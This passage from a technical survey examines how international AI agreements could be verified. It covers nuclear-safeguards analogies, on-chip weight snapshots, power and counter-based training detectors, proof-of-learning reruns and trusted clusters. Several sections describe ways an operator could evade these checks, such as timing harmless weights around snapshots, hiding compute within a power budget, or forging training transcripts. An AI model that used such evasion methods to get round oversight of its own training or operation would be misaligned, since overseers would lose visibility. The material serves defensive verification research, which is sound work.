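The original safeguards agreements were designed to check declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to them. The program became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under agreements of this type. According to experts whom Baker cites, the original negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find such facilities, and had thought that most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry of their own. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors much wider access. Logs on declared chips would similarly miss training on undeclared ones, so both Baker and Shavit also want to track who owns every chip.

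Baker's argument depends heavily on the preparations, which include developing a private, secure and affordable way to check that hardware complies. That was most of the technical problem still unsolved in 2023. Baker therefore shows only that, if engineers solve it, the remaining political obstacles resemble ones that governments have overcome before, which suggests that the engineering would not be wasted. Baker also notes that states are probably less willing to pay for verification in AI than in nuclear arms control, as long as they treat AI security as a low priority.

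The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it looks. Baker reports that the strongest system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, but few states have tested these systems. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while an Additional Protocol applied. Inspections may have deterred other states, or those states may never have wanted to cheat. Since 2025, after Baker's study, the IAEA has lacked access to Iran's bombed sites. This is a different sort of failure, because a state can keep inspectors out even if their methods are good.

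### The analogy in 2026

By 2026, some researchers were asking which parts of arms control an AI treaty should copy. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty has only two parties, they inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of states that inspect each other.

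Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring, with visits to follow up anything unusual. Their figures do not quite establish this. They show that permanent institutions and remote monitoring tend to go together, but not that remote monitoring catches more violations. The link is to be expected, because a network of cameras or sensors needs permanent staff to maintain it and read the data. Individual sites can also restrict the monitoring a treaty provides for, as at Natanz, where the IAEA's enrichment monitors reported only within the site.

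The proposal is to create a new organization instead of giving the job to the IAEA. It would be modeled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons and on the global sensor network that detects nuclear tests. The organization would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud computing, and data that companies volunteer. The proposal does not list a compulsory log on every chip among these sources.

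Andersson Sundén and colleagues also name three limits to the comparison with arms control, including pay and the pace of change. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection procedures for chemical weapons have largely remained valid since 1997, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that its inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

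The third is dual use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian purpose. Uranium is also dual-use, but inspectors can measure its enrichment. Shavit's design partly avoids the problem by applying to rules about things inspectors can count or test.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds arms control's methods useful for AI but raises the more basic objection that the strategic conditions behind them may be missing. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other was its equal and could destroy it. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley therefore considers a limited deal in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance, so that neither surprised the other. Companies would keep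 tamper-evident records of chip use, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories.

Even then, Daley expects three familiar problems of verification to make each other worse. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how heavily a group of chips was used. The answer would also show them how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better AI analysis can extract more secrets from the same data, including data collected years earlier. The inspected country therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows again.

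No technical advance can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

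This is a problem for the monitoring that Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend, since data on electricity and cloud computing reveal much more than compliance. Daley wants monitoring systems that use technical means to separate information about compliance from everything else, and that let the inspected side check what was collected. But whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture, and Daley expects it only to slow the cycle.

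Daley also argues that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. This objection applies to a log that inspectors read afterwards. Nuclear inspectors have more time, because a state that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a weapon. Shavit proposed a partial answer in 2023. Inspectors could look for runs that had reached only a fraction of the forbidden size, and sample chips on a rolling basis, to catch a run before it finished. This would require them to inspect more chips.

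Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defends the analogy in another way, by looking for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The paper compares individual tools because critics who dismiss an "IAEA for AI" usually object to the organization as a whole. It discusses three in detail, and rates a public database of news, research and company announcements about AI as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating. It gives a full inventory of the hardware in each data center a low rating because that would require a central authority with the power to demand one.

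The low rating is a problem for both Baker's and Shavit's proposals, in which inspectors need a complete list of chips before they can draw a random sample.

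## What would a chip record about a training run?

A chip could record the model it is training, as in Shavit's weight snapshots, or only signs of how heavily it is being used. Other researchers have since tested records of the second kind, such as performance readings and measurements of power draw. These expose fewer secrets, but inspectors can check fewer rules with them.

### Taking a weight snapshot

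In Shavit's procedure, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip at every clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor. When this happens, the firmware freezes the chip's work and sends a copy of the weight shard to the host, the ordinary processor that controls the AI chip, for the operator to store. The firmware then computes the shard's hash and lets the chip resume training. Computing the hash adds little overhead if the firmware can use the AI chip's own computing power.

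The firmware has to take snapshots at random times because the operator controls what the chip does between them. If snapshots came every Monday at noon, the operator could load a harmless model at 11:59, let the firmware copy its weights, and return to the forbidden run a minute later. With random timing, the operator would have to keep the harmless weights in memory constantly, which would leave no time to train the forbidden model.

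Shavit's worked example uses an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. The chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot in a given number of days is:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.1 × days)

This gives 95% for a chip that trains for 30 days, but only 26% for one that trains for three.

The chips in a large run work in step, so when the firmware freezes one, all the others may have to wait. The share of time lost therefore grows with the size of the run. At Shavit's rate, a run on 4,000 chips would pause about 400 times a day. If each pause lasted one second, the run would lose about 0.5% of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would pause about every nine seconds and lose almost 12%. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%. Leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to *Verifying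 International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

Shavit would set the snapshot frequency as low as possible. Taking a tenth as many snapshots would cut the loss on 100,000 chips to about 1%. But each chip would then have only a 26% chance of taking a snapshot in 30 days, so inspectors would have to examine almost four times as many chips. Shavit also considers less frequent snapshots, ordered by a server that the inspectors trust. However, the operator might swap the weights before passing the order to the chip.

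### Why one shard can identify a run

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, because it gives no indication of how many other shards there were or what data the model learned from. The shard is useful as a fingerprint. Even if the firmware rounded every number to 0 or 1, a shard of a million numbers could take 2^1,000,000 different forms. A particular combination of code, settings, random starting values and ordered data leads to almost exactly one of them. (The match is not perfect, because small hardware effects make repeated runs drift apart.)

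Suppose an operator trains a model on code for cyberattacks and tells inspectors it is a medical model. The inspectors ask for a training transcript that produces the shard they found. Training on medical data would produce a different shard, so the operator needs either the true transcript or a very good forgery. Shavit thinks it is plausible that forging a transcript would be very hard, but does not prove it.

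A shard also does not show whether it came from a large or small run, so the operator would have to keep transcripts for every run on the monitored chips, including runs far too small for the rules to cover.

With a genuine transcript, inspectors could work out the total computation, examine the data and settings, and test the finished model. They could also enforce rules that combine these checks. Shavit gives an example involving reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. If a developer used more than a set amount of computation to train a coding model this way, the rule would bar the model from exceeding a set score on an agreed test.

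### Finding the weights, and deciding which chips to log

The firmware can copy the weights only if it can find them, and different training programs put them in different parts of memory. Shavit's main remedy is to let the operator declare where they are. The firmware would save those parts of memory together with the compiled program running on the chip. Inspectors could later compare that program with the operator's source code to work out where the program had actually put the weights. Changes to the standard software for writing training programs could make this easier. But operators may refuse to show their source code, so the comparison would need a method that protects it.

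A stricter remedy would have a trusted server check and sign each program in advance, and have the firmware refuse any unsigned program. This would settle the location before training began, but it would also give the server's owner some control over which programs the operator can run.

The problem was still open in 2025, when Baker and colleagues listed it among the main research challenges for on-chip logging, because an operator might disguise the weights. There has been some progress with cooperative programs. The research write-up *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes using low-level performance events to reconstruct where a running model keeps its contents in memory. The test covered inference (using a finished model to produce answers), not training.

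AI chips also run programs unrelated to AI, such as climate simulations, which have no weights to save and no training transcript to explain the contents of the chip's memory. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such programs from training. One suggestion is that the tools that compile non-AI programs should sign their output so that the firmware could recognize it. Another is that every chip should occasionally save copies of its memory and code, whatever it is running, and that inspectors should later determine which copies came from training. That would also record the work of many users to whom the rules do not apply.

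Shavit accepts that some chips must be exempt until someone finds a reliable test. Shavit would also like to exempt chips for teaching and small research projects, where the cost of compliance would be too high. The system could then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator agreed to have monitored. An operator who planned a forbidden run would use unmonitored chips. Shavit hopes governments could press operators to include more chips over time.

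The exemption would be safer if exempt chips could not work together on a large model. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between them, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm this afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a more specific version, in which a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text a model produces for users, but not the far larger updates chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also warn against exempting sites merely because they are small, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together.

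### Recording the work without the weights

A workload summary describes what a chip did without saving any part of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measuring how much computing a chip has done and classifying what kind it was.

To measure the amount of computation, a meter on the chip could count clock cycles or something similar. Inspectors could then account for how a data center's capacity was used. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work used 90% of that, the rest is about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about a quarter of what Shavit's trillion-weight model would need. Confirming the 90% is the hard part, because the count is the same whether the operations were for a weather forecast or a forbidden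 model.

Classification works because training leaves physical traces. When a model answers a question, which is called inference, data go through the network in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the changes to the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and its activity follows a different pattern over time.

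Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's ordinary performance counters are enough to recognize training. They read nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor was. Their data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering on nine models of Nvidia chip. A classifier built from 400 decision trees separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labeled about 3% of the other work as training. When training was disguised in ways the classifier had not been trained on, accuracy averaged 95.2%, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier.

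These counters are already in the chips, and reading them does not measurably slow the work. Reading more detailed counters can slow it considerably. sept-usc's *Wave*, research code for overseeing models through low-level counters, relies on an Nvidia tool for finding faults in programs. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies types of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

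Power draw carries much of the same information. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on AI models it had not been trained on. The weight update stood out most because it mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

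Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that differed from it, rather than teaching a classifier to recognize training. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. The test again used a single H200, with a small model of 168 million weights.

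The method depends on recordings of permitted work with no training mixed in. Kimpson used 340 stretches of such work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training to them made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any increase in false alarms to reveal the problem.

False alarms also add up across a data center. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raised together, which is reasonable for a large training run but would not help with a small one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the training they had spread over several chips, which supports this approach.

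A single meter for the whole building might avoid the problem. In a large run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they tested it only on simulated power data, and other computing work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

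Even if a chip is known to be training, its power use is a poor guide to the number of operations it performs. The energy for one operation depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could plausibly use anywhere from 100 to 150 joules, the operator could run it efficiently with 100 and use the other 50 for hidden work, and the total would still look normal.

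Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a power record on Nvidia's A100. The upper bound was 116% of everything the chip could do in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler format runs faster. An operating schedule designed to deceive the meter hid at least 41%, so a power record alone is too weak to enforce a limit on total computation. The upper bound fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator faced other restrictions.

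O'Gara and colleagues would also look at network traffic, because the ways developers split a model between chips produce characteristic patterns of communication. Traffic could show which chips worked on the same job, something a chip's operation count and power draw don't show directly.

The table compares what each record could verify, assuming that it is genuine and that inspectors have a reliable way to check it.

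| Record | Compute limits | Data rules | Capability limits | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshot with training transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing the model | Weights, data and code, unless inspectors can check them without seeing them |
| Operation count | Yes, if inspectors know which work it covers | No | No | How much computing the operator does |
| Performance counters | Partly, from the time chips spent training | No | No | Type and timing of the work |
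| Power draw | Partly; it detects training but measures operations poorly | No | No | Type and timing of the work, and possibly the model's design |
| Network traffic patterns | Partly, by showing which chips worked together | No | No | Size of the job and how the developer divided it |

How private a summary is depends on how detailed it is. Rahman and Tajdari's counters give no access to weights, training data or settings. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their weights. A recording with ten million readings a second could therefore need its own protection.

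Most of the rules that Baker and colleagues consider would require inspectors to identify the models, data and code an operator used and then test them. These include rules that developers must test a model for dangerous abilities or leave certain data out of its training. A workload summary cannot identify the models, data or code, though it could help with Shavit's problem of deciding which chips need to take snapshots. Baker and colleagues expect that full transcripts would let inspectors verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could add a little forbidden data with very little computing.

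### Reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit's design treats training as the stage that matters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions whether the boundary between training and inference will remain useful. Models can now improve their answers by using more computation during inference, and developers can change a finished model considerably with further training. Training and inference may also come to look more alike on the chip, which would make them harder to classify.

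Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer's software scores them and updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A snapshot from a chip that is only generating attempts would still contain weights from the run, so inspectors could ask for the run's transcript. But the transcript would be harder to check, because one of Shavit's defenses against forgery is to make the operator commit to the training data before training starts. In reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training, and Shavit did not see an obvious way to extend the defense to this case.

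The total is also easy to undercount. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on generating attempts and 2 × 10²⁵ on learning from them. An inspector who counts only the weight updates will miss four-fifths of the computation. A rule with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to specify whether the attempts count.

Developers often apply reinforcement learning after a longer stage of ordinary training. If the reinforcement learning lasts three days, each chip, at Shavit's rate, has only a 26% chance of taking a snapshot during that time. A snapshot from the earlier stage would lead inspectors to a transcript that stops before the reinforcement learning began. Across thousands of chips, many would still hold a later snapshot, but inspectors would need to sample more chips to be confident of finding one.

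The classifiers have had little testing on this kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on prepared examples. Rahman and Tajdari came closer by mixing training with up to 20 times as much inference and by testing a model that learned while in use. A classifier trained only on ordinary work caught 52 to 60% of these cases, and 87 to 100% after training on other disguises.

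A snapshot taken during inference could be simpler to check than one taken during training. The weights of a finished model do not change, so if the operator always divides the model between chips in the same way, a shard's hash will be the same every time. Inspectors could compare it with the hashes of approved models, without repeating any training. Shavit mentions that snapshots could cover inference, but does not develop the idea.

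Such a match would show which model was running but not how people used it. Baker and colleagues' examples of possible rules include filtering dangerous requests and checking a model's answers. Inspectors could verify compliance with those rules only if they had records of the requests and answers. A snapshot also does not show how much computation the model used for each answer. An operation count could, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no comprehensive framework for governing computation when a model is in use.

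## How could an inspector check a record without seeing the model?

A hash in a chip's log confirms that a particular weight shard was in the chip's memory at some moment, but it does not show what training produced the shard. To establish that, the inspector needs the operator's training transcript and a way to test whether the transcript is true.

The simplest test would be to repeat the run and see whether it produces the same weights. Shavit rejects this for several reasons. The inspector would need as much computing power as the operator used, and would see the model and the data. The repeated run would also drift from the original, because chips' rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers. Even a match would prove little if the operator could invent a second transcript that led to the same weights.

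### Rerunning parts of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that needs less computation. They designed it to let a developer prove that it had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's weights, and records the settings and data for each step. A checker later picks two consecutive checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later one. If the two sets of weights are close enough, that segment of the transcript passes.

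One way to measure closeness is:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the weights)

Suppose a model has only three weights. The later checkpoint contains 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and the rerun gives 0.51, −0.20 and 0.09. The distance between them is about 0.014, so the segment passes if the tolerance is 0.05.

Jia and colleagues measured the drift on two image classifiers. They repeated the full training of the smaller one, about 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data in the same order. The result was about 96% as far from the original as a model trained independently from different starting weights. When they reran single steps from saved checkpoints, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. A checker could therefore get a clear answer from short segments but would learn almost nothing from a complete repeat. Having one checkpoint for each pass through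 the training data, which many developers save anyway, was also enough for the check.

An inspector could use the same method to connect a chip's log with a transcript. Suppose the firmware took a snapshot at step 41,300 and the operator has a checkpoint from step 41,000. The operator supplies the stored shard, whose hash must match the one in the log. Rerunning the 300 steps from the checkpoint should then produce weights very close to those in the shard. This comparison needs the shard itself because the rerun matches only approximately, and a hash can only confirm an exact match.

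The rerun ties the snapshot only to the checkpoint before it. The operator could still have invented the earlier history, so the inspector has to rerun other segments too. Jia and colleagues picked the segments in which the weights had changed most. Other researchers have since defeated the early schemes.

If the inspector picks segments at random, the operator cannot prepare for the choice. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of the segments in a transcript are false and that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. The chance that 45 random checks find at least one is:

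chance = 1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90

The number of checks depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If the run has 10,000 segments, the inspector repeats 0.45% of it. For Shavit's trillion-weight model, that would take about 220 H100s one month.

Random checks are much less likely to catch a lie that affects only a few segments. If 1% of the segments are false, the inspector needs 230 checks for the same 90% chance of catching one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 45 checks will almost certainly miss it. Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little enough computation to run on every segment.

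### Ruling out a false transcript

Proof-of-Learning is designed to protect a model's owner. It assumes that the forger is an outsider who has a copy of the finished model but not its training history, and that a forgery is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than training the model. Neither assumption holds for an operator who is hiding a forbidden run. The operator knows the true transcript, can build a false one from it, and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original training.

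Shavit therefore defines a stricter requirement, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It combines rules for how the operator trains and reports with a test that the inspector applies. The test must accept a true transcript with high probability, and no feasible method should reliably produce a passing transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the true ones. Shavit rates such a protocol by J, the most computing time that the inspector's test can take, and F, the least that a reliable forgery can take. A good protocol has a small J and a very large F. Shavit did not have a protocol with a proven F and left finding one to later researchers.

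The inspector also starts from a single shard, so a forger might match that shard and make up the rest of the model. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model, but does not prove it. The made-up parts would need a plausible training history of their own, and they would have to feed the right numbers into the real shard at every step.

Some rules about how operators train models would make records harder to forge. Shavit would require operators to compute a model's starting weights from a public formula and a short number called a seed, so that an inspector can recompute them. Without this rule, an operator could claim that a logged shard was the random starting point of a run that had not yet begun, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Developers often have good reasons to start from an existing model,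 and Jia and colleagues would then require a verified record for that model too.

The operator would also commit to its settings and its ordered training data before training starts. The firmware could log a hash of this commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before any snapshot. When the operator commits, it does not know what weights the run will produce or when the firmware will copy them, so it cannot tailor false data to fit them. Mailbox declarations at enrichment plants rely on the same principle.

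Finally, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret. An operator who must submit a transcript without knowing the tests cannot be sure that a forgery will pass. Shavit notes that the IAEA does not disclose all its methods either. But secrecy may not last, because operators will want to examine any test program before letting it run on their model, and they could then prepare for it.

### An isolated cluster that both sides trust

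Someone has to load the real weights and data to rerun a segment. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of AI chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.

The operator at first gives the inspector only hashes of the settings, the data and the checkpoints. It may also have to disclose a few numbers, such as the distances between checkpoints, to help the inspector choose segments. The inspector enters the hashes for the chosen segments into the cluster, and the operator loads the matching files. The cluster hashes the files to check that the operator has not switched them, reruns the segments, and outputs only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

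If the transcript passes, the inspector can use the same cluster to check whether the training followed the rules. A program could search a random sample of the training data for forbidden material, or run an agreed test on the finished model. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data or the weights.

The inspector has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, and the operator has to trust that it cannot leak anything. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could guard it together. The cluster would need chips similar to the operator's, so Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of AI chip.

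That could be difficult if an operator uses rare or secret hardware. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest that the operator rerun the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The inspector would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the two would repeat the process until the remaining work was small enough for the inspector to check.

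Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that on-chip weight logging was one to five years away. Baker and colleagues listed the trusted clusters among the things that still had to be built. Without them, an operator would have to either expose its model or refuse the check.

### The experiments of 2023

Choi and colleagues were the first to test some of these ideas on language models. Their problem, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data, was narrower than Shavit's because it involved showing which data produced a model but not verifying the settings.

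In this scheme, the developer derives the seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data itself. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number of its choice, and hashes the result. Changing a single character in one document gives a different seed and therefore a completely different order. If the developer later swapped in false data, its checkpoints would no longer match the order those data required.

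They also found a cheap test that inspectors could apply to every segment. A language model briefly performs better on text it has just seen in training. Choi and colleagues measured this as:

memorization = average error on unseen text − error on the training text

Suppose the model's average error on unseen text is 3.2 and its error on a particular passage is 3.0. The memorization of that passage is the difference, 0.2. Memorization should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then slowly fade. If it doesn't jump, the model probably did not train on the passage at the point recorded in the transcript.

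They tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps while saving a checkpoint every 1,000. By testing 1% of the data, they could detect when a segment left out as little as 5% of the text it was supposed to include. The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights, and was clearer in larger ones. The tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns.

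The memorization test does not reveal extra data, because an inspector cannot test a model on text that the operator has not declared. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a single segment, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. But they expected a modest amount of extra data in a few segments to escape detection. This is a serious gap for a rule that bans training on certain data, such as code for cyberattacks.

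Their method also gave the inspector full access to the model and the data, and they left confidentiality to future work. It did not cover reinforcement learning, a limitation that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) restated a year later.

### Closing off other forgeries

By 2025 there had been few experiments of this kind. Baker and colleagues collected about a dozen further conditions that a transcript might have to meet, but found it unclear which would be enough to rule out every forgery.

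One of their ideas is for inspectors to account for nearly all the computing in a data center, which would leave the operator little for making a false transcript. That would bring the problem closer to the easier one that Jia and colleagues studied. But inspectors would have to verify the declared work by rerunning parts of it before they could subtract it from the total, so each check depends on the other. Power records are also a weak basis for the total, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found.

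Baker and colleagues also point out that the training code might be false. It could copy in weights that the operator had prepared earlier, and rerunning it would reproduce them exactly. They would therefore require the code to have the standard structure of training, with separate parts for measuring the error, calculating how each weight should change, and updating the weights. Inspectors could replace the part that calculates the changes with their own version and check whether the result stayed the same.

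### How closely can a rerun match?

The tolerance in Proof-of-Learning is a weakness because a change within it will pass. Researchers have tried to shrink or remove the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the trainer logs how it rounded numbers and the auditor rounds them the same way.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for the slightly different results that different chips give, and measures how large these differences are in honest training. It compares gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, because small deviations are easier to see in them than in the weights. With fixed settings, the test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments and caught every deviation tried, including skipped data and outdated updates. Random checks added 14.3% to the total computation. The method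 is meant for companies that pay others to train models. It relies partly on a deposit that a cheating provider would lose, but losing a deposit would probably not matter to a government hiding a weapons project.

An exact match is possible in some cases. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Besides the weights, they had to save details such as the internal state of the training algorithm, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. If large runs could be reproduced this exactly, inspectors could compare hashes directly and would not need to allow for small differences.

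But Xia and colleagues studied fine-tuning in which the original model stays fixed and only a small add-on, called an adapter, changes. Ordinary large-scale training is much less repeatable. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that repeating a training run on clean equipment would give different weights, so a hash mismatch "proves nothing". *SciCheck* (2026) describes checking whether the record looks like genuine training instead of whether it matches one correct result. A well-funded forger would have a better chance of meeting that less demanding standard.

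Xia and colleagues also tried to choose better segments to check. After the trainer seals its records, the auditor gives extra attention to steps where the reported error or update size looks unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had secretly changed the update size. When the trainer had skipped updates without leaving unusual readings, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. Operators who know what looks suspicious can avoid it, so inspectors still need a large random sample.

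Exact matching is easier for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's outputs exactly without slowing down, unless the software uses certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions and how the work was divided between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how inspectors could use this. They would pick a stored hash of a data center's network traffic, and the operator would have to recreate that traffic in a verification facility from the original requests and answers. The paper does not cover the design of the facility.

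### Checking without a trusted cluster

The methods of Xia and colleagues and of Su and colleagues both reveal the model to whoever reruns the training. In principle, cryptography could keep it secret without a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. An operator could prove that each update to the model followed from the data it had committed to, without showing the inspector the data or the weights.

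In 2023, Shavit considered such proofs far too slow for training, and they still are for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-weight model could take more than a day.

Researchers have therefore started with adapters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the trainer commits to a set of permitted data, proves that every batch came from it, and combines the proofs for all the updates into one short proof. A proof that covers only the outcome of training takes less computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can prove that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation needed does not depend on how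 long the training lasted. This might work for checking a limit on a model's abilities, but it would not show what data or how much computation went into the model.

Liu and Sharma's method is faster. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns random updates during training. The trainer then publishes a certificate that others can check with little computation. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and at the largest size training took at most 1.19 times as long. The certificate hides the training method, but the person checking it still needs the finished model. The method also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for comparing research results, but the operator Shavit considers may have help from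 a government's hackers.

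## Where would the records be kept, and what if the owner withholds them?

Shavit's design gives inspectors a secure copy of the hashes, but the weight shards and training transcripts stay with the operator. An inspector can rerun part of a training run only if the operator still has those files and agrees to load them into the trusted cluster.

### Hashes, shards and transcripts

Shavit describes two places to store a snapshot's hash. The firmware can write it to a small permanent memory on the chip that no other software can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash and send it to a central server that the inspectors trust. The chip then stays frozen until the server confirms that the hash has arrived. On-chip memory would suit a secure data center with no connection to the outside world.

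The operator stores the shard itself, and keeps the training transcript, including the checkpoints, until inspectors check it.

Shavit expects the operator to report every logged hash to the inspectors, along with hashes of the transcript that accounts for it. When inspectors later examine a chip, they can find any snapshot the operator left out. Once the operator has reported a transcript's hash, it cannot change the transcript without the inspectors noticing, but it can still lose the files or refuse to produce them.

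Dividing the records this way makes sense because a hash is tiny and reveals nothing about the model, so an operator has little reason to object if an outsider holds it. The shards and transcripts are bulky and contain the operator's most valuable secrets.

### How much there is to store

Shavit gives no total for storage, but the snapshot rate in the worked example allows a rough estimate. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip takes 36.5 a year. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a year's hashes take up about 1.2 kilobytes, less than a page of plain text. A chip could therefore easily store all the hashes it makes over its lifetime.

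The snapshots are much larger. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the firmware copied all of it every time, each chip would produce at most 2.9 terabytes a year, and 100,000 chips would produce 292 petabytes. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

The real figure should be much lower, because the firmware needs to copy only the weights. During training, a chip's memory also holds the calculated changes to the weights, running averages that the training method uses, and intermediate results for the current batch. A shard of one billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes.

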